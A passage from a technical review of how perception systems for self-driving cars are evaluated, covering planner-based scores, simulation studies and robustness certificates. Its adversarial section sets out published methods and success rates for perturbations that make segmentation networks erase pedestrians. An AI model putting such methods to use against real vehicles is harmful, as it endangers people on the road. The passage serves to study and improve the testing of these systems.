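In a simulated head-on encounter, two predictions of the other vehicle's movement were equally far from the truth. The prediction that veered into the car's path had a sensitivity of 0.90, and the one that veered away had 0.21, compared with 0.57 for the true movement. The weighting rule starts at 1 and adds any excess over the true movement's sensitivity, so the dangerous error gets a weight of 1.33 and the harmless one a weight of 1.

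For real traffic, they learned the cost from 128 nuScenes scenes. Paths that minimised it stayed close to the human paths, with an average maximum error of 0.6 to 0.7 m in each direction. To score a detector, they divided the distance allowed for a match by 1 + g_a, so that boxes around important road users had to be more accurate. This lowered a leading detector's average precision. Stricter matching could not have raised it, but the drop shows that some of the less accurate boxes belonged to road users who affected the cost.

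This version has two weaknesses in how it scores missed people. Stricter matching doesn't change the score for a person with no box, because that person counts as one miss either way. And as the formula is written, the collision term for detection depends only on the nearest road user at each moment, so it gives no weight to a pedestrian 20 m ahead while a parked car is 2 m away.

### When the plan stays the same by luck

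Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, argue that the change in a plan is a poor measure of how serious an error is. A long detour around a cone that doesn't exist may do little harm, while a slight swerve can end in a collision. An error can also leave the plan unchanged by luck. In their example, a detector reports two false cones, one on each side of the car's path. The car drives between them as it would on an empty road, but only because the gap happened to be wide enough.

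Their remedy is to measure how strongly the planner prefers its plan. They assume that it assigns each action an expected utility EU and picks the highest. If a* is the best action given the true objects, its advantage over an alternative a is EU(a*) − EU(a). Their score, TIP, is the largest loss of advantage over any alternative:

TIP = min over a of { [EU(a*) − EU(a)] with detected objects − [EU(a*) − EU(a)] with true objects }.

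A score of 0 means that the error did not weaken the preference for a*. More negative scores are worse.

In one of the paper's examples, a car 2 m wide drives towards a cone that stands between 2 and 3 m to one side of its centre line. The detector places the cone between 0 and 1 m to that side. Driving on has a utility of 0 if the car clears the cone and −10 if it hits it, and braking hard always has a utility of −5. Driving on is therefore better than braking by 5 with the cone's true position but worse by 5 with the detected one, so TIP is −10. Li and Yang call the part of an error that changes this comparison planning-critical and the rest planning-invariant. In this example, only a third of the error is planning-critical.

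Ten drivers also compared 258 pairs of real scenarios and judged which perception error was worse. Where the scores disagreed, the drivers agreed with TIP over NDS in 82% of cases and over PKL in 61%. TIP's advantage over PKL is modest, and this study, like the earlier one, measured opinions rather than crashes.

TIP can also rate missing a closer obstacle as less serious than missing a farther one. Li and Yang simulated a car at 14 m/s whose planner limits braking for comfort and needs about 30 m to stop. TIP rated missing a stationary obstacle at 30 m as worse than missing one at 20 m, because the car would have hit the closer one even if it had detected it. PKL rated the miss at 20 m as worse. Braking would still have reduced the impact speed at 20 m from 50 km/h to roughly 32 km/h, but TIP doesn't count that reduction if the planner's utility treats all collisions alike.

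### A missed pedestrian at a red light

Suppose the car is approaching a red light, and a pedestrian is crossing just beyond the stop line. The detector misses the pedestrian, but the planner brakes for the light. In this made-up example, stopping has a utility of −1, running a red light has a utility of −50, and hitting a person has a utility of −1,000.

| Situation | Utility of stopping | Utility of driving on | Advantage of stopping | Plan |
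|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, pedestrian detected | −1 | −1,000 | 999 | Stop |
| Green, pedestrian missed | −1 | 0 | −1 | Drive on |
| Red, pedestrian detected | −1 | −1,050 | 1,049 | Stop |
| Red, pedestrian missed | −1 | −50 | 49 | Stop |

At the red light, the plan is the same with and without the pedestrian, so comparing plans gives a difference of zero. TIP is −1,000 at both lights, but at the red light this requires the planner to have considered driving on. If its only options there are gentle and firm braking, both ending at the line, the pedestrian affects neither and TIP is also 0.

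Whether the miss should count depends on what the score is for. The miss did no harm on this drive, so a score that only records what happened can ignore it. A score used to compare detectors should count it, because the colour of the light has nothing to do with how well the detector finds people, and the same miss at a green light could kill someone. If 80 of the 100 crossing pedestrians in a test set meet a car that is already stopping, a score based only on changed plans depends on the other 20.

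This happens with real data. Philion and colleagues found that in the scene where a leading detector did best by PKL, the car was waiting at a light and the detector had reported several people who were not there. They acknowledge that detecting people on the pavement is crucial for an autonomous taxi, and they don't recommend using PKL alone.

Counting every miss that could matter in some other situation would amount to ordinary recall. A narrower rule would count a miss only if the missed person alone would have been enough reason to brake. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind to decide which parts of an image a detector should re-examine at high resolution. Its braking controller responds to whichever object requires the hardest braking. If two objects each justify hard braking, removing either one changes nothing, although removing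 both might. The method therefore checks every object that justifies the current action by itself.

When they instead checked only objects whose individual removal would change the action, the F1 score for braking episodes fell from 46.7 to 32.5 on the Argoverse-HD recordings but stayed at 69.0 on nuScenes. The effect of redundant reasons to brake can therefore vary greatly between recordings. Under this rule, the pedestrian at the red light would count if stopping for them alone required a deceleration of at least 1 m/s², the controller's threshold for slowing down.

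To test the effect of undetected objects, the same paper also inserts a hypothetical object at each location and checks whether the controller's action changes. This gives a map of where a miss would matter. The map is empty when the car is already braking hard, because no stronger action exists, so the map alone cannot reveal misses of the red-light kind.

### What planner-based scores offer

The main advantage of these metrics is that they put all errors, including false alarms, on one scale. A speed error of 5 m/s and a box that is 25% too large are not obviously comparable, but each changes the plan or its utility by some amount. These metrics also allow an object's importance to depend on the whole scene.

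There is also good evidence that better detection does not reliably lead to better decisions. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Ho (2026) ran one detector at low and high resolution, gave both outputs to a braking controller, and scored each command against what the true objects required. Across 850 nuScenes scenes, higher resolution changed the controller's loss in 2,893 of 34,149 frames and increased it in 46.9% of those. In one frame, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution, but the system mistakenly placed the bus in the car's path and braked hard.

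Even so, Schreier and colleagues point out that none of the papers that introduced PKL, the cost-based weights and TIP showed that its score predicts driving results better than average precision does. In their own simulator tests, differences between plans predicted collisions less well than average precision did.

### Dependence on the planner

The same perception change can help one planner and harm another. In Pham Cong and Ho's experiments, the losses of both the braking controller and the neural planner behind PKL changed in 79 frames. In 40 of those frames, one improved and the other got worse. On another dataset, higher resolution changed one published planner's safety loss in 45 of 1,440 situations and a simpler planner's in 5.

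They also tested how well each score identifies the frames where higher resolution would help most. The table shows the share of the best possible improvement achieved when each score was used to select 20% of the frames. The detected objects had exact positions in this test.

| Score used to choose frames | Measured against the planner's own plan on true objects | Measured against the human driver's path | Measured by the braking controller's loss |
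|---|---|---|---|
| PKL | 87% | 36% | 24% |
| TIP | 85% | 38% | 17% |
| Risk-weighted detection errors, no planner | 46% | 18% | 58% |
| Random choice | 12% | 6% | 12% |

PKL and TIP predicted changes in their own planner very well, partly because they were built on it. They did much less well against the human driver's path. For the braking controller, a score that uses no planner did best. That result reversed when the system had to estimate positions from the camera image, where PKL reached 29% and the risk-weighted score 23%.

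A planner can also be a poor reference because it drives badly even with perfect perception. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two planners the true objects within view of the cameras. One completed 89.7% of the driving events without a collision or other failure, and the other completed 56.8%. If a plan based on the true objects leads to a failure, a similar plan based on detected objects is not evidence of safety.

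Li and Yang accept that their results hold only for the planner used. They recommend verifying that planner thoroughly first and comparing only scores that come from the same planner. Other researchers leave the planner out. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) keeps average precision but limits it to visible objects that affect planning, and matches boxes by their corners because planning depends on how much clearance there is. Kaul and colleagues' braking measures also need no planner. Leaving out the planner makes scores easier to compare, but it brings back hand-made rules about what matters.

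### Planners that do not react to people

If a planner produces the same path whatever objects it receives, every detector gets a perfect score, including one that reports nothing. If the planner reacts to cars but hardly to pedestrians, missing a pedestrian would barely affect a detector's score.

The published PKL planner raises some concern because its input marks all detected objects the same way, without their class. A standing person therefore differs from a car only in covering fewer cells. The planner also receives no traffic-light state and can only infer a red light from the surrounding traffic. A tester could check whether its plans respond to pedestrians by deleting true pedestrians from the input in scenes where the human driver stopped for them. If the plan barely changes, the planner is unsuitable for scoring pedestrian detection.

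Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, run a similar check on end-to-end models. These have no separate object list to replace, but many represent each detected object internally as a vector, called a query. The check removes one query at a time and measures

r_i = ‖ plan with all queries − plan without query i ‖.

It then compares this influence with a physical estimate of whether the object could affect the car, based on the object's position, movement and class. For SparseDrive, relevant road users had on average 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones. In some frames, however, an irrelevant object shifted the plan as much as a relevant one. A detector that missed such an object would get a worse planner-based score even if the miss improved the plan.

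The usual planning scores do not reveal this problem. When Guo and colleagues suppressed the irrelevant objects, SparseDrive's standard open-loop results changed by less than 0.1 m. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) notes that driving models without any perception can get competitive open-loop scores on nuScenes. A good open-loop score is therefore not enough to show that a planner is suitable for judging detectors.

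A tester can still vary the image when an end-to-end model has no accessible queries. Pham Cong and Ho halved the width and height of the camera images given to one such model. In the cases where resolution made a difference, returning to full resolution worsened the result 42% of the time. This test measures the effect of image quality on driving, but it can't show which missed object was responsible.

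### Errors that matter a second later

A planner-centric score usually evaluates one moment at a time. If a detector misses a pedestrian crossing in front of a car stopped at a red light, the error doesn't affect the score at that moment, because the car would stay stopped either way. If the light turns green while the pedestrian is still crossing and still undetected, the plan based on true objects differs sharply from the plan based on detected ones, and the score reflects the error. If the recording ends before then, the score never reflects it.

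Similarly, a planner that does not predict that a person on the pavement will step into the road makes the same plan whether or not the detector has found them. Once they step out, a system that had missed them lacks the estimate of their movement that earlier tracking would have provided. PKL includes two seconds of past detections, so it can reflect part of this disadvantage, but only after the person's movement affects the plan.

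The planner's range also limits PKL. The grid ends 60 m ahead, which is enough for most city driving, but at 100 km/h a car needs 69 m to stop under the braking assumptions used earlier. A person 65 m ahead is outside the grid, so missing them would not change PKL, even though the car is already too close to stop in time.

Extending the grid would fix the range, but the evaluation would still be limited to single decisions. Pham Cong and Ho compared the effect of a perception change on one decision with its effect over eight seconds of simulated driving. The two effects had the same direction in 57% of the 70 cases in which the driving result changed (95% interval 41 to 73%), which is not clearly better than chance.

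## Adversarial experiments on the perception network alone

The errors discussed so far were either worked out on paper or made by networks on ordinary images. In an adversarial experiment, researchers cause errors on purpose by searching for a small image change that alters the network's output. This tests whether people can vanish from a real network's mask while its score stays high, but it can't show how often that happens by chance.

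### Perturbations of bounded size

An adversarial perturbation ξ is a set of small numbers that an attacker adds to the colour values of an image. In most studies, "small" means that no value changes by more than a fixed amount ε:

|ξ_i| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

Colour values run from 0 to 255, and segmentation studies often set ε to 8 or 10, which is 3 to 4% of the range. Metzen and colleagues used 10.

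The attacker usually has a copy of the network. To hide people, they choose a target mask, such as the same street without pedestrians, and a loss J that measures how far the network's output is from it. They then calculate how J responds to each colour value and move every value a small step α in the direction that lowers J:

new ξ = clip[ξ − α · sign(∂J/∂x)],

where "clip" cuts every value back to the range from −ε to ε. Metzen and colleagues repeated this step 60 times. An attacker who only wants to do damage instead raises the loss measured against the true labels.

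Under this limit, the attacker can change every pixel by the full ε at once. Some studies limit the Euclidean size of the perturbation instead:

√(Σ_i ξ_i²) ≤ R.

Here the changes add up, so an attacker who leaves most of the image alone can change the remaining pixels more.

### Why segmentation differs from classification

An image classifier gives each image one label, and an attack succeeds if it makes that label wrong. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so an image of 1,024 by 512 pixels gets 524,288 labels. Each label depends on a wide area of the image, and these areas overlap, so the attacker cannot choose the noise for one label independently of the others. A change that turns one pixel from "person" to "road" may push another back to "person". To reduce this competition, Metzen and colleagues dropped a pixel from the loss once the network gave it the attacker's target class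 with more than 75% confidence.

What counts as success also depends on the attacker's goal. One attacker might want 99% of the labels to be wrong, while another might want the network to miss a single child and label everything else as before. A score that suits one goal can be useless for the other.

### Hiding pedestrians in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) tried to remove one class from the mask and leave the rest unchanged. They used half-size Cityscapes images and a network with an IoU of 55.5%. As in Metzen and colleagues' attack, the target mask replaced people with the nearest background. With ε at about 10, the noise hid over 85% of the person pixels and preserved over 97% of the background. Noise placed only on the people also hid most of their pixels.

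This noise had to be computed separately for each image. Metzen and colleagues looked for a single pattern that works on all images. They averaged the gradient over 1,700 training images with pedestrians and built the pattern from a repeated square tile, which kept it from overfitting the training images. On Cityscapes images not used to compute it, the pattern hid 92% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 86% of the background. Patterns made for a single image hid nearly all pedestrian pixels and preserved nearly all of the background.

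The universal pattern worked this well only because the attackers gave people extra weight in the loss:

J_ω = (1/N) · [ω · Σ J(person pixels) + (1 − ω) · Σ J(other pixels)],

where N is the number of pixels. With ω = 0.9999, each person pixel counts 9,999 times as much as a background pixel.

| Weight ω | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss, all pixels equal | 41% | 96% |
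| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

The network and the noise limit were the same in every row. With equal weights, people make up such a small part of the loss that the attack has little effect on how the network labels them. Testing with an attack that maximises an average over pixels can therefore greatly underestimate how easily people can be hidden.

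The pattern hid more pedestrian pixels at higher noise limits, from 34% at ε = 2 to 81% at ε = 5 and 93% at ε = 20. The pattern for ε = 10 also worked without adjustment on CamVid, another set of street images, where it hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the background.

Carrying a pattern over to a different network was harder. Metzen and colleagues had also computed a pattern that made their network output the same street scene for any image. On PSPNet, a newer network, this pattern reduced the IoU with the true labels from 75.8% to 8.8%, but it did not produce the intended scene, with which the output had an IoU of only 9.5%.

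These results are now mainly of historical interest because the network was an early design and the attacker needed exact control of the digital image. Tests of the whole system are needed to determine whether such attacks change what a vehicle does.

### What pixel accuracy would have shown

Neither team reported how much pixel accuracy fell, but their figures allow an estimate. Suppose people fill 1% of the image. The universal pattern changes 92% of those pixels and 14% of the rest:

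0.92 · 1% + 0.14 · 99% = 14.8%.

Pixel accuracy could therefore fall by almost 15 points, which any tester would notice, but nearly all of the drop would come from the damaged background and less than one point from the missing people.

A perfect per-image pattern leaves the background intact and lowers the score by about one point in total. Fischer and colleagues' patterns would lower it by at most about four. These are estimates because both teams measured changes against the network's output on the clean image, and some of the labels that changed were already wrong.

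The mIoU would fall more, since "person" is one of 19 classes. If the person IoU fell from 0.70 to zero, mIoU would lose 3.7 points. The attack would be obvious from the person IoU itself. Publishing the IoU of each class is therefore an easy way to detect the loss of all pedestrians, but it hardly helps detect the loss of one, as the two-pedestrian image showed.

Even the share of pedestrian pixels hidden does not determine how many people are hidden. If 8% of pedestrian pixels survive the attack, they could be scattered fragments of everyone or one large pedestrian whom the attack left untouched.

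### Ten attacks and a bias against small objects

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers compute perturbations as the network learns and train it on the altered images. By the early 2020s, several papers had reported segmentation networks that resisted attack and performed almost as well as ordinary ones on clean images. Robustness normally reduces accuracy in image classification, so Halmosi and colleagues suspected that the tests had been too weak.

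They ran ten attacks with a limit of 8 on each image and kept the worst result. They tested 22 adversarially trained networks, some downloaded and some they trained themselves, on Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs.

Networks trained on half clean and half altered images had practically no robustness. One of them had a pixel accuracy of 92.8% on clean Cityscapes images and 0.04% under a set of attacks. One attack from the set, used alone, left its accuracy at 83.4%, so a tester who used only that attack would have called the network robust.

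Training only on altered images made networks more resistant to attack but greatly reduced their mIoU on clean images. On Cityscapes, the pixel accuracy of one such network fell only from 83.3% to 69.8% under attack. But its clean mIoU was 31.2%, less than half that of the ordinary version, and dropped to 20.3% under attack.

The two strongest networks came from another group, had a more modern design and were trained only on altered PASCAL VOC images. For the larger network, mIoU with pixels pooled by class fell from 73.5% to 32.7% under attack, while mIoU averaged over images and limited to foreground objects fell from 43.5% to 7.5%. The second measure excludes the background, which could explain part of the difference between the two results. The smaller network allows a direct comparison.

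| mIoU of the smaller network | Clean | Under attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels, pooled by class | 72.1% | 32.8% | 45% |
| All pixels, averaged over images | 74.1% | 13.2% | 18% |
| Foreground only, pooled by class | 79.7% | 43.1% | 54% |
| Foreground only, averaged over images | 42.3% | 7.3% | 17% |

Pooling makes the network look far more robust than averaging over images does, whether or not the background is included. Halmosi and colleagues attribute this to a size bias, in which the network is more robust on large objects, which dominate the pooled score, while the attacks delete small ones. The masks they show fit this explanation. In the masks for one pair of photographs, the attacks removed the small birds completely but left much of a large bird.

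The size bias has not been demonstrated for street scenes. On Cityscapes the pattern was, if anything, reversed. The network whose pooled mIoU fell to 20.3% had an image-averaged score of 22.7% under attack. But the two networks with the size bias were never tested on Cityscapes, so this result does not show that they would protect distant pedestrians. Image averaging is also a weaker test there, because people close to the camera can keep a street image's score up, while a PASCAL VOC photograph often contains a single object.

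*On the Robustness of Segment Anything* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence against a general size bias. It reports attacks on SAM, a large segmentation model that outlines whatever object the user points to. On 200 street images from KITTI, the strongest attack reduced mIoU by almost the same amount for relatively large objects (from 0.776 to 0.567) as for relatively small ones (from 0.779 to 0.560). Unlike a car's network, SAM had the advantage of a user's point marking where the object was. It was also not trained to resist attacks. The size bias may therefore result from adversarial training on a pixel average, but neither study tested that explanation.

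### Larger benchmarks and newer attacks

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) extended such testing to many more networks by introducing two open benchmarks, one with 76 segmentation models on four datasets and one with 61 object detectors on two. Together they contain 6,139 evaluations under adversarial attacks and under ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and snow. Each model's main robustness figure is its lowest mIoU or mAP under any of the attacks.

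Nearly all the segmentation models failed completely when attacks could change each colour value by up to 8, the usual limit, so the test could not rank them. Under milder attacks, which limited the Euclidean size of the change, models with better scores on clean images also tended to be more robust. Detectors with better clean scores also did better under fog, blur and similar corruptions, but were hardly more resistant to attack. Transformer models, a newer type of network, did better under corruptions than older convolutional ones. Larger model size alone helped only moderately.

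The detector results may be too favourable because the team used general-purpose attacks that run on every architecture, and they acknowledge that these may overlook weaknesses specific to detection. The benchmarks' "worst-case" score is the score under the worst attack, averaged over the whole dataset, so it does not show the result for the worst-affected person.

Robustness to ordinary disturbances is weak evidence of robustness to attacks. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) compared attacks with non-adversarial disturbances on driving images from the BDD100K dataset. A detector's average precision kept falling as attack strength rose from 0.25 to 16. Non-adversarial disturbances had no effect up to a strength of 4 and only a slight one beyond that. Adversarial results are therefore a poor guide to how often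 a detector will miss people in normal use.

Results also depend on the dataset and on what the attacker may change. *SegPAR* (2026) studied attacks that alter only a few pixels. Adversarial training gave substantial protection on Cityscapes but very little on PASCAL VOC, a difference the paper tentatively attributes to the higher resolution of the Cityscapes images. This is another reason not to assume that a robustness result on general photographs also holds for street scenes, or the reverse.

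Most recent segmentation papers still score attacks by mIoU. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) reports an attack that pushed mIoU below 3% within ten steps, and *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) uses mIoU to evaluate universal patterns against SAM3, a successor to SAM. For detection, the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists a measure closer to the danger, the "disappearance rate", which is the percentage of objects that a detector misses completely after the attack. The survey's main measure for segmentation is the drop in mIoU.

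*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM* (2026) goes further in separating kinds of failure. It tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images and can return boxes, against visible patches whose colours the attacker chooses. The evaluation has three steps:

1. Cover the same area with a plain grey patch and keep only the images in which the model still finds the target. This excludes failures caused by the covering itself.
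2. Replace the grey patch with the adversarial one.
3. Record whether the model returns no valid box, draws its box around the patch, or puts the box somewhere else.

The distinction between a missing and a misplaced box matters to a planner. The grey control is also useful because some models were weak even without an attack. On street views of pedestrians from Waymo's vehicles, one model located only 27.6% of targets without any patch. A tester who counted all its failures would wrongly attribute many of them to the attack.

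### Why a robust mIoU does not protect one person

Even if a network's mIoU stays high under every attack in a benchmark, people may still be easy to erase from its output, for two reasons.

An attack only shows the failures that a particular search found. A stronger attack may do more damage, as happened with the network whose accuracy went from 83.4% to 0.04%.

The other gap would remain even with a perfect search. Suppose someone had proved that no perturbation within the limit could lower the mIoU of the two-pedestrian image by more than D points. Erasing the distant pedestrian costs 0.08 points, so the proof rules out that erasure only if D is below 0.08. The fully adversarially trained network on Cityscapes lost 11 points, more than a hundred times as much. For a person who makes up a share s of all person pixels, on a benchmark with K classes and an otherwise perfect mask,

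loss of mIoU from erasing the person = s / K.

Pooling the score over many images shrinks s. In a test set of 500 images like this one, erasing one distant pedestrian would lower mIoU by 0.00016 points, a loss too small for any realistic robustness result to exclude.

The weighting experiment by Metzen and colleagues suggests that a network can withstand the attack that does the most overall damage and still fail to protect people. With the same noise limit, the attack hid 92% of pedestrian pixels when it was aimed at people, compared with 41% when it targeted all pixels equally. Removing one person without regard for the rest of the mask should be easier still, because the attacker has fewer competing labels to deal with, but none of these segmentation studies measured this person by person.

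An attack can turn buildings into vegetation and fences into walls without changing the predictions for pedestrians, so a low robust mIoU does not prove that people vanish either, unless it is close to zero. If the mean over 19 classes is 0.04%, the person IoU can be at most 19 times that, or 0.76%, so people are almost entirely missing from the prediction.

### Certificates for pixels and for people

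A search for perturbations that change a network's output can miss some. A robustness certificate addresses this with a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation up to a given size can change a particular output.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, produce certificates for single pixels. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, run the network on each copy and count the labels that each pixel receives. If a statistical test shows that one class wins with a probability above a threshold τ, the pixel gets that class and a certificate. Otherwise the method abstains. A certified label cannot change under any perturbation whose Euclidean size is at most

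R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.17. The tests are corrected for the large number of pixels, so all certificates in an image hold together with a probability of at least 99.9%.

On 100 full-size Cityscapes images, the method labelled 88% of pixels correctly with a certificate and abstained on 11%. Its mIoU was 0.59, compared with 0.81 for an ordinary network, and each image took about 93 seconds.

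Such certificates can give a guarantee about an individual pedestrian, whereas a robust mIoU is an average. If 600 of a pedestrian's 900 pixels are certified as "person", no perturbation within the radius can change the label of those 600. Whether they are enough for the car to brake depends on the planner's threshold.

However, the share of a person that is certified depends on their size in the image. The method tends to abstain near boundaries between classes, and most of a small person lies close to the outline. Suppose it abstains on a band four pixels wide inside each outline. The near pedestrian, at 400 by 150 pixels, would have 93% of its area certified, while the distant one, at 45 by 20 pixels, would have 49%. The published average doesn't show this difference. Abstaining on 11% of a full-size image leaves about 230,000 pixels without a guarantee, enough to cover 250 distant pedestrians.

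A certificate also guarantees that a label is stable, not that it is right. If the network labels a pedestrian "road" on the clean image, those pixels can still be certified as road.

The certified radius of 0.17 is also tiny. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value in a full-size Cityscapes image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean size 79, over 450 times that radius. If the attacker changes only the 900 pixels of the distant pedestrian, a perturbation of size 0.17 allows an average change of less than one brightness level out of 255 per colour value. The certificates are valid, but they cover much weaker perturbations than those used in the attacks described above.

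Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid the repeated runs. They build a network whose outputs can change at most L times as much as its input, where L is called the Lipschitz constant. For a correctly labelled pixel i, this gives a safe radius

r_i = (score of the top class − score of the runner-up) / (√2 · L).

To change several pixels, an attacker needs a perturbation whose squared size is at least the sum of their squared radii. The certificate assumes that the attacker changes the pixels with the smallest radii first, until the Euclidean budget ε is used up. The number of pixels changed by then is an upper limit on the damage. The calculation takes about 0.1 seconds per image, roughly 600 times faster than smoothing with comparable certificates.

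On Cityscapes with a budget of 0.1, the certified pixel accuracy was 81.8%. The certified IoU for "person" was much worse:

| Budget ε | Guaranteed person IoU |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% |
| 0.01 | 31.8% |
| 0.025 | 21.2% |
| 0.05 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% |

The paper does not state that both results come from the same network, but the arithmetic would predict the contrast. An attacker who may change up to a fifth of the image can concentrate all the changes on people. Massena and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the small share of pixels that people occupy. The figures are also pessimistic, because the calculation allows every combination of output changes within the budget, including many that no real perturbation could cause. In their tests on pet photographs, actual attacks did less damage than the certificates allowed, and the gap widened as the budget grew. A guaranteed person IoU of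 3.8% therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could reduce it that far.

The same method can certify one connected region of the mask. The tester takes only the pixels of that region and calculates the smallest budget that could change n of them:

budget² ≥ r_1² + r_2² + … + r_n²,

with the weakest pixels first. Massena and colleagues did this for polyps in endoscopy images, asking what it would take to change 90% of a polyp's pixels. For pedestrians, this would be close to a guarantee per person, but it favours large people. If every pixel had a safe radius of 0.005, changing 80% of the near pedestrian would take a budget of at least 1.10, and changing 80% of the distant one would take 0.13. Two people who overlap in the mask also form a single region. A guarantee that half of the region survives would still hold if one of two equally large adults disappeared.

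*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) sorts the pixels of a mask into robust, non-robust and unknown. If most of the pixels covering a pedestrian are unknown, the analysis gives no useful guarantee for that pedestrian, no matter how many road pixels are robust.

*LipSSD* (2026) explains that detectors are harder to certify because they output a set of boxes and not a single class. This is true even though a guarantee per person seems more natural for detectors, which already report separate objects. Existing work has bounded the worst-case IoU for detectors that look for one object, such as a runway, and has used smoothing to certify the coordinates and classes of boxes. Smoothing is difficult to use where a detector must respond quickly, such as when a pedestrian steps into the road.

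## Simulated driving: which scores predict collisions

A robustness certificate, like AP and mIoU, describes only the perception network. To learn whether such scores predict collisions, researchers run many perception models, one at a time, in the same simulated car on the same routes. They then compare each model's offline score with what happened during its drives.

The papers usually summarise the comparison with Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 or −1 when all points lie on a sloping straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. A better detection score should go with fewer collisions, so many of these correlations are negative, but several papers omit the minus sign.

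### Sixteen detectors, one planner

Schreier and colleagues trained eight lidar detectors of different designs and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours of training, giving 16 models. Each model drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km through dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. A tracker linked the detections, estimated speeds and passed on only objects it had followed for four consecutive frames. A neural planner, PlanT, then chose the path. The simulator supplied the car's lane and the state of the traffic lights, so the driving systems differed only in their detectors.

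The team counted collisions of any kind and recorded CARLA's driving score. This score is the completed share of a route multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, averaged over all routes.

One of the offline scores was the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). Half of it is mAP, with matches decided by the distance between centres, and half is the accuracy of the matched boxes:

NDS = (1/10) · [5 · mAP + Σ_k (1 − min(1, E_k))],

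where E_1 to E_5 are the average errors in position (in metres), size, heading (in radians), speed (in m/s) and attributes such as "parked". A detector with an mAP of 0.40 and errors of 0.3, 0.25, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 has an NDS of (2 + 3.55) / 10, or 0.555. A missed person lowers only the mAP half. The other half may even improve, because a person whom the detector would have located badly no longer counts towards the average errors. Schreier and colleagues used a matching distance of 1 m and left out the attribute error, which is specific to nuScenes.

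| Offline score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| AP | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average distance between plans | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| AP weighted by accuracy of heading | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Distance between the plans' end points | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Ordinary AP predicted collisions well. If AP and collision counts both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.903 means that, in a random pair, the detector with the higher AP has fewer collisions about 86% of the time. For the average distance between plans, the figure is 78%.

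NDS's advantage over AP seems to come partly from how it matches boxes. When the team switched off all the accuracy terms, the remaining score still correlated at 0.82 with the driving score. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which an overlap threshold turned small position errors into misses.

Weighting AP by inverse distance, so that an object 10 m away counts four times as much as one 40 m away, raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955, the highest in the study. This is better evidence for distance-based weights than any of the re-scored recordings gave. The same weighting lowered the correlation with the driving score because, according to Schreier and colleagues, it favours defensive cars, which complete less of their routes.

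With only sixteen models, the correlation of 0.85 between NDS and the driving score has a wide 95% interval, about 0.62 to 0.95. The two saved copies of each design probably drive alike, and if that leaves effectively eight independent models, the interval widens to 0.37 to 0.97. The experiment therefore supports a strong link between detection scores and driving, but it cannot show that NDS predicts collisions better than AP, because their correlations differ by only 0.004.

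Two features of the set-up probably raised the correlations. First, the team gave half of the models only half the training to make the models more varied, and a relation is easier to see over a wide range of quality. Second, the team computed the offline scores from recordings of the same drives in which the collisions happened. A benchmark score normally comes from other streets and traffic, so its link to collisions is likely to be weaker.

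Planner-centric metrics compare plans made from detected and true objects. Schreier and colleagues tested only those that measure the distance in metres between the two plans. They describe the planning KL-divergence but did not test it, so its correlation with collisions remains unknown. Using a single planner throughout the experiment favoured the metrics they did test, but these still predicted collisions less well than AP. Another planner might rely on different cues from the detector, which could change the ranking of the scores.

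### Boxes that leave the near side uncovered

A detector can find every pedestrian and still cause a crash if it places them too far away. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, therefore score how well a predicted box covers the object as seen from the car. USC stands for "uncompromising spatial constraints" and has two parts. In the camera view, it measures the share of the true box G that the predicted box P covers:

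IoGT = area(P ∩ G) / area(G).

In the view from above, it compares the distances from the car to three points on each box, namely the nearest corner and the leftmost and rightmost corners that face the car:

ADR = [ Π_i d_G(i) / max(d_P(i), d_G(i)) ]^(1/3),

where d_G(i) is the distance to point i of the true box and d_P(i) the distance to the same point of the predicted one. The score for a matched pair is

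USC = IoGT × ADR.

Suppose the three points of a pedestrian's box are 10 m away, and the predicted box covers the pedestrian completely in the camera view. USC is 0.91 if the predicted points are 11 m away and 1 if they are 9 m away. An ordinary position error would be about a metre in both cases, but only the 11 m prediction overstates how much room the car has.

A box that is far too large can also score 1, although it could make the car brake for nothing, and a missed pedestrian has no box to score. The team therefore averages USC over matched objects and classes (mAUSC) and combines it with NDS, which does count misses and false alarms:

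NDS-USC = ½ · (NDS + mAUSC).

To test the score, Liao and colleagues simulated a car parking itself while a pedestrian crosses the driveway. The car brakes fully when its detector reports an object within braking range. The researchers ran twelve camera-based models 100 times each, varying the lighting and the pedestrian's type, speed and timing. The intervals in the table were calculated from the correlations and the number of models.

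| Score | Correlation with collision rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
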